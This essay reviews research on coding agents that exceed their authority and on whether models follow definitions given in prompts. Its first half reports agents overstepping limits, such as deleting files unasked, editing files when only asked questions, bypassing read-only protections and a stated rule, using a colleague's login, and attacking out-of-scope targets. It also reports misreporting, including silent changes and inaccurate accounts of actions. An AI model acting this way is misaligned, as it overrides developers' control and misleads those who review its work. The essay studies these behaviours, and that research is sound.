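*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured eleven kinds of misbehaviour on about 7,400 coding tasks. In one type of task, similar to "clean up this folder", the researchers put a file from an unrelated project into a folder of two to nine source files, and the agent had to remove the one that didn't belong.

Across this and other file-management tasks, OpenHands and another open-source agent, smolagents, deleted files without being asked in 8 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B, all from 2025.

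Many violations were smaller. When Do and colleagues gave an agent a function's written description and asked for the code, GPT-5 also changed the description in 50.5 per cent of runs in smolagents and 59.3 per cent in OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code did so in 2.2 per cent. Rewording a description seldom does damage, but the developer wrote it and might not notice the change.

Some of the benchmark's highest figures are poor measures of whether agents exceed their authority. The reading errors that Do and colleagues report in up to 98.5 per cent of cases include skipping a needed file as well as opening an unneeded one. An agent that skips a needed file may do the job badly, but it hasn't exceeded its authority.

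Do and colleagues argue that better prompting would not fix these failures, because the agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge. Their remedy, CODE-KIT, reduced misbehaviour by 52 per cent for smolagents and 32 per cent for OpenHands, and the agents also completed more tasks. But CODE-KIT combines special-purpose tools with written guidelines about common misbehaviour. The results therefore support changing the tools, but they do not rule out that the guidelines also helped.

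### Questions taken as orders

Lim and Neo tested newer models in more realistic conditions. They took 100 real sessions in which developers had worked with a coding agent and cut each one off partway through. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then simulated the developer and the computer for up to three more exchanges. The researchers call this a continuation audit. They ran it with three models and three situations, for a total of 900 audits. No model said it was being tested, and a model may have suspected a test in only five audits.

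In one situation, the simulated developer asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 audits. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

In one case, the developer asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and said it would fix two files, but it edited three and added a change that nobody had mentioned. When asked about feasibility, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

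People often phrase requests as questions, which partly excuses models that act on a question. A passenger who asks "Could you close the window?" wants the window closed. A developer who asks "Why is this page so slow?" may well want the agent to speed it up, but she may also be about to decide that the page isn't worth keeping. An agent that answers the question and offers to fix the page serves her in both cases.

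The count also includes harmless edits. A human reviewer checked ten of these audits and disagreed with the automatic judge about three, in which the model had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept the strict count because their definition covers any file. After adjusting for how they chose the ten audits, they estimate that the reviewer would confirm about 55 per cent of the judge's positive verdicts. Ten audits are too few to make that figure reliable, but the rate of edits that change how a program works is probably well below 31 per cent.

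In about seven in ten audits, the model got the lowest score on Lim and Neo's ten-point scale of overeagerness, meaning it stayed within its mandate.

### A locked file and an explicit rule

In another situation, the developer asked for a change to a file that turned out to be read-only. The models bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. They mostly treated the protection as a fault to repair, which is sometimes correct, because a file can become read-only by accident.

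GPT-5.6 Terra went further than that in one audit. After its first attempt to unlock the file was blocked, it found a second setting that also prevented changes. It removed that too, edited the file, and kept working for about sixty more messages without telling the developer.

Lim and Neo then repeated the same 100 audits after adding a rule to the project's standing instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any audit, but Kimi K3 still did in 13.

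This is better evidence for explicit scoping than the "Scope of consent" test, because the models are newer, the sessions began as real work, and the rule prevented nearly all of the violations. The rule also addressed a real ambiguity, since the models couldn't tell from a read-only setting alone whether someone had set it on purpose.

That ambiguity can't explain all of Kimi K3's remaining violations. In one audit, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and concluded that it had to "work around it". In another, it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put its code in a different file.

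Kimi K3 bypassed the protection far less often after the researchers added the rule, but its average overeagerness score rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89. Breaking a stated rule counts as much worse on this scale than overstepping an unstated one, so a few serious violations can outweigh many mild ones.

In the third situation, which concerned identity, the agent's own login failed while it was submitting code for review, and a colleague's login was available. Models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, although in some of the others they never came across it. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the developer's work under a colleague's name. When the developer objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, the model used the colleague's account again to do so.

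A frontier model can also act outside a stated boundary. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercises, even though the institute had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for instance because nothing explicitly forbade it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently if it suspected a simulation.

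In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

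### How long a permission lasts

An agent may also rely on permission it received earlier for something else. Lim and Neo describe a session in which a developer approved a set of corrections to a document with "go ahead and apply all of them to main.tex". The file was locked, so the agent tried to change the file's permissions, clear the lock, replace the file with an edited copy, and finally gain administrator rights. It stopped only when the computer required a password.

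The developer had approved the corrections before anyone knew about the lock. By Lim and Neo's standard, approval covers the removal of a protection only if the user knows that the agent will remove it. "Go ahead" therefore authorised the edits but not the unlocking. Earlier approvals are still relevant, because if a user has already agreed to several similar changes, another one is less of a departure from what she wanted.

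*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for a permission that was valid when the user gave it but has since become outdated or too broad. A permission can decay because the task is finished, the user has changed her instructions, or the data has become more sensitive. An expiry time solves only part of the problem, since the permission can still outlast the task or expire before the task is finished.

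Suppose an engineer at a hosting company tells an agent at 9 a.m. that it may restart a server. At noon, she is moving the customer database to that server, and a restart would corrupt it. The permission hasn't expired, and she hasn't withdrawn it, but she would refuse if the agent asked her now.

Software can make this worse by storing an approval without its circumstances. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) models the process as two points in a program. At the first, the program saves the user's decision in a record, *G*. At the second, it compares a proposed action, *a*, with *G* and returns "allow" or "ask".

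When a program reuses a recorded approval, the details in the record determine what the agent can do without asking again. Suppose a developer approves the deletion of a folder called "build", which the agent can recreate in a minute. If the record says only "may delete folders in this project", the program will later let the agent delete a folder of customer photographs without asking. If the record also includes the folder's name, the program will ask before letting the agent delete the photographs. But it will still let the agent delete "build", even if the developer has since put something there that she can't recreate.

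*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent with persistent memory can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, whereas an agent that starts afresh with each task loses its old permissions. In most cases, no mechanism detects the outdated permission. The survey describes one proposed safeguard, in which a user's stated intention applies for a single session and can reduce what the agent's credentials allow but never extend it.

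It is better for an agent to ask for fresh approval when something important has changed, or before an action that would be hard to undo, than to ask before every step. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, users who face too many requests get tired of them and grant broad permissions to make them stop.

### Needed edits and permitted edits

Some evidence makes coding agents look more restrained. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the project's tests, and counted the block as needed if a test failed. They did the same with patches that human developers had written for the same tasks.

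On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Most of the extra edits added or changed tests (61 per cent) or were documentation (13 per cent). Outside test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines.

On average, 88.7 per cent of a model's code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4 per cent of a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, the averages were 79.7 per cent for models and 78.5 per cent for developers.

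The models' small lead on SWE-bench Verified depends on what the tests cover. Goel and colleagues also used a stricter check, which counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch did. By that measure, the models were 4.5 percentage points behind the developers. This check favours the developers because it treats their patches as the standard.

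About 11 per cent of the models' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, and 89 per cent of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues tested changed how the program behaved. When the researchers asked the models to review their own patches and remove anything they couldn't justify, the models found only about a third of the unneeded code. The researchers also mention earlier work in which prompts asking for minimal changes barely helped.

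These results don't contradict the findings about overeager actions, because an edit can be necessary without being authorised. In the locked-file audits, the developer's task required an edit to the protected file, but the project's rule prohibited it. That edit would count as needed under Goel and colleagues' method. A developer can also authorise an edit that isn't necessary, for example by asking for thorough comments that no test requires.

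Goel and colleagues looked only at successful patches, which are well suited to finding surplus code but don't reveal most of the serious damage. An agent could fix a bug perfectly, delete the only copy of the database credentials from another folder along the way, and still get full marks for its patch.

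## What happens when a word is defined, and when the definition is missing

A definition of "emergency" in the hosting company's prompt helps only if the model uses it in place of the word's usual meaning. The definition also has to reach the model. Companies often keep definitions in one document and instructions in another, and a model given only the instructions would have to detect that a definition is missing.

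Wu and Xiao (2026) tested separately whether models follow a definition in the prompt and whether they indicate that one is missing, in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. The best models they tested almost always followed a definition when the prompt included one. When it didn't, the models' answers gave little sign that a definition was missing.

### Following a stated definition

Tests of redefined words go back to a public contest that offered cash prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then asks a simple question about it. One of its 1,244 items redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The right answer is 4, but a model that keeps the usual meaning answers 3. People who checked a sample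 of the items agreed with the answer key every time.

In every model family McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. They suggest that a model draws on both its training and the prompt, and that larger models relied more heavily on their training. Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found the same decline in Google's PaLM models. Accuracy fell from 71.5 per cent with 1 billion parameters to 44.1 per cent with 540 billion, on questions where guessing would get half right. Putting one solved example before each question raised the largest model's accuracy to 69.1 per cent. With an example of the task, the model could therefore use a new meaning more often than its first score suggested.

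Wu and Xiao gave the same 1,244 items to three models from 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning on about 98 per cent of the items, so the redefinitions had changed their answers.

The items have been public for years, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would inflate their scores. Even so, the old pattern doesn't hold for the strongest models of 2026. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, still fails often.

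### The Trademarks clause

Wu and Xiao give an example from a real distribution agreement. One clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about any unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the contract defines elsewhere as the names listed in Exhibit A. If another firm starts selling under a confusingly similar name that isn't in Exhibit A, the distributor has no duty under the definition to report it.

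GPT-5.6 Terra answered this question incorrectly when given only the reporting clause, and correctly when also given the definition. Its first answer was reasonable given the clause alone, because in ordinary usage a manufacturer would want to hear about a confusingly similar name, and nothing in the clause shows that the word has a narrow meaning. The capital T might prompt a lawyer to look for a definition, but it doesn't show what the definition is.

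Wu and Xiao attribute such errors to knowledge that a writer assumes the reader shares. Whoever drafted the reporting clause expected readers to have the whole contract, so they did not repeat the definition. But a language model may see only a small part of the contract, because many systems search a long document for a few passages that look relevant and give the model only those. When Wu and Xiao tested such systems on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

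### Ordinary words cause the most errors

To find out which words cause errors, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The vocabularies included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words that kept their usual meaning. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages that used these terms, without seeing the definitions.

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers |
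|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models made more mistakes on redefined common words than on made-up words. The usual meaning of a common word may fit the passage well enough to seem right, whereas a made-up word has no prior meaning, so the model has to work it out from the passage.

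A company is likely to explain its acronyms and product names because they look unfamiliar. Words such as "customer", "urgent" and "closed" seem to need no explanation, but they are more likely to mislead a model if the company uses them in a special sense.

### How many errors a definition repairs

Adding a definition to a prompt can correct some answers and make others wrong. The rescue rate is the share of wrong answers that a changed prompt corrects, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a prompt that changes almost no answers from one that corrects many and makes as many others wrong.

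Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 532 of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies (70 per cent). Wu and Xiao then asked the questions again with one of three texts added: the source's own definition, an explanation that a model had drafted from the source, or an explanation that DeepSeek V4 Flash had written without seeing the source. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 questions about real contracts, first without the contract's definition and then with it.

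| Questions | Text added | Errors fixed | Rescue rate | Right answers spoiled | Corruption rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented terms | Source definition | 209 of 229 | 91.3% | 6 of 532 | 1.1% | 70% to 97% |
| Invented terms | Explanation drafted from the source | 196 of 229 | 85.6% | 6 of 532 | 1.1% | 70% to 95% |
| Invented terms | Model's own explanation | 86 of 229 | 37.6% | 79 of 532 | 14.8% | 70% to 71% |
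| Contracts | Contract definition | 163 of 320 | 50.9% | 83 of 1,180 | 7.0% | 78.7% to 84.0% |

The model's own explanation changed 165 answers but improved the total by only seven. Asking a model to define its terms before it answers doesn't give it any information about the source. If the hosting company asked its assistant to define "emergency", the assistant would neatly restate the meaning it already assumed.

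The right option often shared words with the definition, so part of the improvement on invented terms might come from matching words. The researchers therefore looked separately at 180 questions where a check for shared words found no such clue in any of the three texts. The source definition still raised accuracy from 61.7 to 91.1 per cent, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4 per cent. The check may have missed other clues, but shared words can't account for most of the improvement.

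The contract definitions helped much less. With them, GPT-5.6 Terra still got 240 questions wrong, down from 320. It had also missed 157 of those 240 without the definition, but it had answered the other 83 correctly.

Whether a definition helps overall therefore depends on how often the model is right without it. If a is the accuracy before the change, r the rescue rate and c the corruption rate, then:

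> New accuracy = a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × r

For the contracts, this gives 0.787 × 0.930 + 0.213 × 0.509, or 84.0 per cent. The definition raises accuracy only when the answers it fixes outnumber those it spoils, which means (1 − a) × r > a × c. Solving for a gives:

> a < r / (r + c)

At the contract rates, the limit is 0.509 / (0.509 + 0.070), or about 88 per cent. A model that already answered more than 88 per cent of the questions correctly would do worse with the definitions if the same rates applied to it.

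This limit is close to GPT-5.6 Terra's estimated accuracy without definitions, which was 86.8 per cent across all 6,529 questions in the collection. The estimate is weighted because Wu and Xiao deliberately included many difficult questions among the 1,500. At the same rescue and corruption rates, definitions would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is only a rough guide, since the rates probably differ between easy and hard questions, but it is a reason to measure corruption before adding a glossary to a system that already works well.

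### Why half the contract errors remained

A contract definition often depends on other parts of the contract. The definition of "Trademarks" is useless to a reader who doesn't have Exhibit A. For one question the researchers reviewed, the contract's publisher had redacted the exhibit containing the answer.

A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by likely cause. It judged that the usual meaning had prevailed over the definition in 53 cases, that the question was defective in 39, that a link to other information was missing in 35, and that the definition was insufficient in 15. It gave one error a different label and left 14 unlabeled. Wu and Xiao treat these labels as exploratory, and nobody has confirmed them. If the labels are roughly right, only about a third of the remaining errors came from not following a definition that was provided.

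Another contract test, with 671 questions built around definitions, had much better results. Accuracy rose from 77.2 per cent without a definition to 90.3 per cent with a drafted explanation and 98.2 per cent with the contract's own words. A definition seems to work very well when the answer depends on what it says, and less well when the reader also needs other clauses. The drafted explanation's lower score suggests that paraphrasing a definition can lose important details.

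The answer keys are a serious weakness in all these figures. Models wrote most of the questions and drafted the keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources, both supported the key for 18 of the questions about invented terms but only 13 of those about contracts. Both supported only 3 keys in a further set on the slang of Reddit communities, and 5 in another on the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. Wu and Xiao treat the last two sets as exploratory.

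One of the two researchers also reviewed 27 questions by hand and found 14 of them invalid or insufficiently supported by the source. In one, the answer options were the letters A to D with no text. In another, the answer key treated removing something as required when the contract only permitted it. The review focused on questions that the checking models had disagreed about, so it doesn't show that half of all the questions are bad.

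Removing the 14 questions hardly changed the study's main rankings, but most of the other answer keys remain unchecked. A model that reads a definition correctly will still lose the point if the key is wrong. The true rescue rate for contracts may therefore be higher than 51 per cent, and the corruption rate lower than 7 per cent. The results for invented terms are more reliable, because the researchers chose the meanings themselves and their answer keys were more accurate in the check.

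It is also unclear how often a missing definition matters in everyday work. Adding definitions changed scores by at most 0.3 points on one existing contract benchmark and 1.1 points on another. Wu and Xiao designed their own questions to test the boundaries of definitions, and most questions about a contract may not depend on those boundaries.

### Why repeated answers and confidence give little warning

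A missing definition would do less harm if it made the model's answers vary. A developer could then ask the same question several times and define the word only where the answers differed.

Wu and Xiao tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. After the model's first answer to each of the 761 questions, they collected ten more, using settings that allowed some random variation. On 93 of the 229 questions the model had first got wrong, all ten new answers repeated the same mistake. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 of the 229 wrong, or 62 per cent. For common words with a new meaning, 65 per cent of the errors remained.

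For another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten new answers were right. This is odd because the first answer should have been the model's most likely one, and ten random draws would rarely all differ from it. The first and later answers may have been generated under slightly different conditions, so the exact share of stable errors is uncertain.

The researchers also asked the model how confident it was. They measured each warning signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5.

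| Type of term | Disagreement among ten answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Made-up word | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both signals were close to useless for redefined common words, which also caused the most errors. This is likely because asking again adds no information. A model that takes "Trademarks" in its ordinary sense will probably do so every time and give answers that make sense under that reading. Agreement shows that the model reads the word consistently, but not that the contract uses it the same way. Stated confidence has the same flaw, because the model can be rightly sure of what a word usually means without knowing what it means in this document.

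In the insurance tests described earlier, by contrast, a model's verdict could change with the wording of the question, and a developer can at least notice that kind of instability.

Asking a second model may not help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the questions on invented terms that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29 per cent expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Both models presumably learned much the same everyday meanings.

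Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its own confidence, gave confidence scores that better separated its right answers from its wrong ones when definitions were present. On contract questions, the scores had an AUROC of 0.64 without definitions and 0.87 with explanations drafted from the contracts. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures describe different sets of errors, but they suggest that a model can judge its own answers better when it has the relevant facts.

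These tests measure only indirectly whether a model notices that a definition is missing. Every question had four options and required an answer, so no model could reply that it needed the definitions page. Wu and Xiao did not test whether a model would ask for clarification, decline to answer or search the contract if it could. An agent with access to the whole document might routinely look up capitalised terms, even when their meaning seems clear, and a developer could instruct it to do so.

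### "Means" and "may mean"

Other parts of the prompt, such as the sentence containing the defined word, can also override the definition. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, studied this by having nine models translate Mandarin sentences into English. The prompts gave new meanings to 150 familiar nouns. In one, the word for "programmer" meant "apple". The models were GPT-5.5 and a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families.

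Overall, the models used the supplied meaning in 75.1 per cent of their translations. The rate was 85.9 per cent when the sentence suited the new meaning, as in "These programmers are ripe enough to eat", and 64.3 per cent when it suited the old one, as in a sentence about someone's career. The models used the supplied meaning somewhat less often for common words than for rare ones, which fits the idea that a more familiar old meaning is harder to override.

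Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered use of the supplied meaning from 75.1 to 57.3 per cent, and every model used it less. Most of the fall came from sentences that suited the old meaning, where the rate dropped from 64.3 to 39.4 per cent, compared with a drop from 85.9 to 75.3 per cent in sentences that suited the new one.

This is sensible, because "may mean" leaves open whether the new meaning applies, and a careful human translator would also look to the sentence for help. A hedge in an instruction therefore weakens a definition most where the definition is most needed. If the hosting company writes that an emergency "may include" a fault affecting one customer, the assistant still has to decide whether the florist's shop counts.

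The models also used definitions they were told to ignore. When one version of the prompt told them to ignore any newly created rule about words and then supplied one, they still used the supplied meaning 59.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 29.1 per cent of the time, and never with its reasoning mode on. With reasoning on, it also used the supplied meaning more than 99 per cent of the time in the other versions of the prompt, so it could tell which definitions to follow and which to ignore. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the two Qwen3 models, which then used the supplied meaning almost every time, even when told to ignore it.

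Repeating the definition up to five times in the same place didn't reliably increase its use. Putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised the rate to 86.6 per cent, but also made the models use the definition more often when the prompt told them to ignore it. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out unsuitable definitions instead of including them with a warning.

In each of the four open model families, the larger model used supplied meanings more often than the smaller one, the reverse of what happened with Redefine. That isn't always an improvement, since the larger models also used a meaning they had been told to ignore. The experiment covers only nouns in artificial sentences, with one sentence pattern for each of five categories, so its percentages are a poor estimate of how often a real glossary would fail.

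### One later sentence

Later text in a prompt may also affect whether a model follows a definition given at the top. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, using one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words.

For example, a prompt might tell the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", then ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". On average across the word pairs, redefinitions like this raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered the probability of the normal completion ("mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent.

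The researchers then inserted one sentence between the redefinition and the question, without saying it was related to either. Its effect depended on how it fitted the redefinition.

| Redefinition | Inserted sentence | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
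| "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

The same sentences had little effect without the redefinition, so the model wasn't just repeating a word it had recently seen. Goworek and Dubossarsky can't rule out that repetition played some part, though.

They also tried other wordings on 56 of the pairs and found the same general pattern. Stating that the redefinition applied "for the rest of this conversation" did not stop the next sentence from undoing it. Another wording limited the redefinition to the next sentence, so it should have expired by the time the question came, and returning to the normal word was the right response.

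The instruction was about how the model should interpret a word, but the researchers measured which word the model wrote. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" might understand every sentence that way and still write "mouse" when describing a mouse. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect a change in the model's word choice rather than a failure to apply the definition.

The model is also small and dates from 2024, and it had no chance to reason before answering, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the frontier models of 2026. But the situation is common. The hosting company may define "emergency" as a fault on its own side, but its customers will still use the word for late invoices and forgotten passwords. The assistant has to keep applying the company's definition when it follows the company's instruction, while understanding that customers mean something else.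 A developer can check whether the customers' usage affects the assistant by running the same request with and without a few such messages before it.

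## When a category definition competes with the model's own concept

Suppose the hosting company wants to know how many emergencies it had last year. It gives a model the year's messages and a codebook, a written set of category definitions that an annotator must apply to texts. The codebook defines an emergency as a fault on the company's side that makes a customer's site unreachable. The model agrees with an experienced employee on 90 per cent of a sample of messages.

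That doesn't show that the model applied the definition. Most faults that take a site offline are also emergencies in the ordinary sense, so a model that relied on the word's ordinary meaning could score almost as well. The two meanings lead to different answers only in less common cases, such as when a customer takes down his own shop by deleting its files.

A model labelling text can use a category's name, its definition and any labelled examples in the prompt. These normally lead to the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model used. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that adding explanations and coding rules to the category names made open models substantially better at classifying political events, but warns that better scores don't prove the models applied the rules. To find out, researchers have to use names, definitions and examples that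 point to different answers.

### Attaching definitions to other names

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this by moving each definition in a codebook to a different category name. A codebook with two invented entries shows how such an audit works.

| Category name | Original definition | Definition after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| RALLY | A crowd gathers in one place for a cause | A crowd walks along a route for a cause |
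| MARCH | A crowd walks along a route for a cause | A crowd gathers in one place for a cause |

A news article reports that 200 people walked from the library to the town hall to demand a new bus service. With the original codebook, a model answers MARCH whether it reads the definition or just recognises a march. After the swap, the definition that fits the article belongs to RALLY, so a model that follows the definitions answers RALLY, while one that relies on the names still answers MARCH. If the codebook has a third category, such as DEMONSTRATION, the model may choose that instead, which matches neither of these answers.

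In general, let a codebook have labels ℓ₁ to ℓ_J with definitions d₁ to d_J. The audit uses a rearrangement, π, that gives definition d_j the label ℓ_π(j), where π(j) is never equal to j. For a text that human coders placed in category j, the two main outcomes are:

> Follows the definition: answer = ℓ_π(j)
>
> Keeps the original label: answer = ℓ_j

Mishra and colleagues applied this to news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 1,000 documents from each dataset, using ten rearrangements. The last column shows the share of randomly chosen labels that would match the new definition.

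| Dataset | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Another label | Invalid answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Political violence | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions about as often as it would have by guessing at random. It kept the original label more often on all three datasets, but on two of them most of its answers matched neither the original label nor the reassigned definition. Some of those answers were probably ordinary mistakes, because the model also did poorly on political violence and manifestos when the codebook was intact.

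A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the definition in 24.5 per cent of cases for both protests and political violence, but never for manifestos. It kept the original label in 57 per cent of cases for protests, 45 per cent for political violence and 49.5 per cent for manifestos. These figures are less reliable than Mistral-7B's because they come from one rearrangement and 200 documents per dataset.

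The audit shows which set of labels the answers match but not why. A model might keep MARCH because of the name in the codebook or because the article contains the word "march". *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reports a case of the second kind, in which Mistral-7B answered RALLY for an article with the word "rally" in its first sentence, although the text fitted the definition of a demonstration. The paper also found that Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did worse when the category names were swapped or replaced with neutral ones such as LABEL_1.

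### Training that raises the score

Developers often respond to a poor score by fine-tuning the model on human-labelled texts. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,710 to 20,978 such texts per dataset, then repeated the audit. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B, original label | Mistral-7B, definition | Llama-3.1-8B, original label | Llama-3.1-8B, definition |
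|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | +10.8 | −3.9 | +9.9 | −3.0 |
| Political violence | +29.4 | −0.2 | +19.0 | +1.2 |
| Manifestos | +7.8 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +2.0 |

Fine-tuning made both models keep the original labels more often under every rearrangement. Both models followed the definitions less often on protests, and only Llama-3.1-8B on manifestos became reliably better at following them. But with the normal codebook, fine-tuning improved both models' scores on all three datasets, so it would have looked successful on an ordinary accuracy test.

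One would expect this from the training data, because every text came with its original label. A model could label every text correctly by learning which kinds of text go with which names, without using the definitions. If a company fine-tunes a model on last year's decisions and then changes its definition of "emergency", the model may keep applying last year's policy. Training on several versions of a codebook, with different correct answers, might teach a model to use the definitions, but the study didn't try this.

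### The pull of examples

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the texts most similar to each new document and put them in the prompt with their labels. Adding these examples to the codebook raised Mistral-7B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.40 to 0.55 on manifestos and from 0.55 to 0.77 on political violence.

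Most of that gain didn't require a language model. A simple program that gave each document the most common label among the same examples scored 0.52 and 0.76. The examples therefore helped mainly because similar texts tend to have the same label, and much less because they helped the model understand the definitions.

The researchers then swapped two labels in the examples, such as PROTEST and RALLY, without changing the texts. The next table covers documents the model had previously given one of those labels and shows how often it switched to the other, first with the examples alone and then with the original codebook added.

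| Dataset | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Political violence | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |
| Manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |

The codebook helped Llama-3.3-70B a fair amount on protests and manifestos, but hardly at all on political violence. Adding the codebook also put the list of category names in the prompt, so the definitions may not account for the whole effect.

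Examples can also help an author get the answers a new definition requires. When every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, Mistral-7B scored only 0.02 to 0.03 against the new definitions. After the researchers relabelled the examples to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. The model may have been copying the examples, since changing the definitions alone had changed so few answers, but more of its answers now matched the new codebook. An author who revises a definition should therefore also revise the examples, because old ones can override it.

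### Correcting a concept of toxicity

Moving a definition to an unrelated name is an artificial test, but in content moderation the same word does have competing definitions. For instance, one organisation uses "toxic" only for attacks on people because of their race or religion, while another includes any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of online messages with different definitions. The models included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. Each model classified 1,000 messages from each collection, first with only the name of the task, then again with the collection's definition, four labelled examples, or both. The researchers also tried software that refines prompts automatically.

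These better prompts corrected 34.8 per cent of the wrong answers. The rate ranged from 27.8 per cent for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models weren't consistently easier to correct.

Even the 34.8 per cent correction rate overstates the benefit. The models got about 20 per cent of the messages wrong at first, so correcting that share of their mistakes would by itself have raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Supplying the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent, so the new prompts must also have turned many right answers into wrong ones. No other type of prompt did better on average.

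Mistakes were hardest to correct when the model was confident. Prompts corrected 51.8 per cent of the errors in which a model had rated its confidence between 60 and 70 out of 100, but only 20.8 per cent of those rated above 90. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models examples, then gave them the definition, and finally asked them to reconsider. By the third attempt, the models had corrected 18.7 per cent of all their errors and 8.5 per cent of the confident ones.

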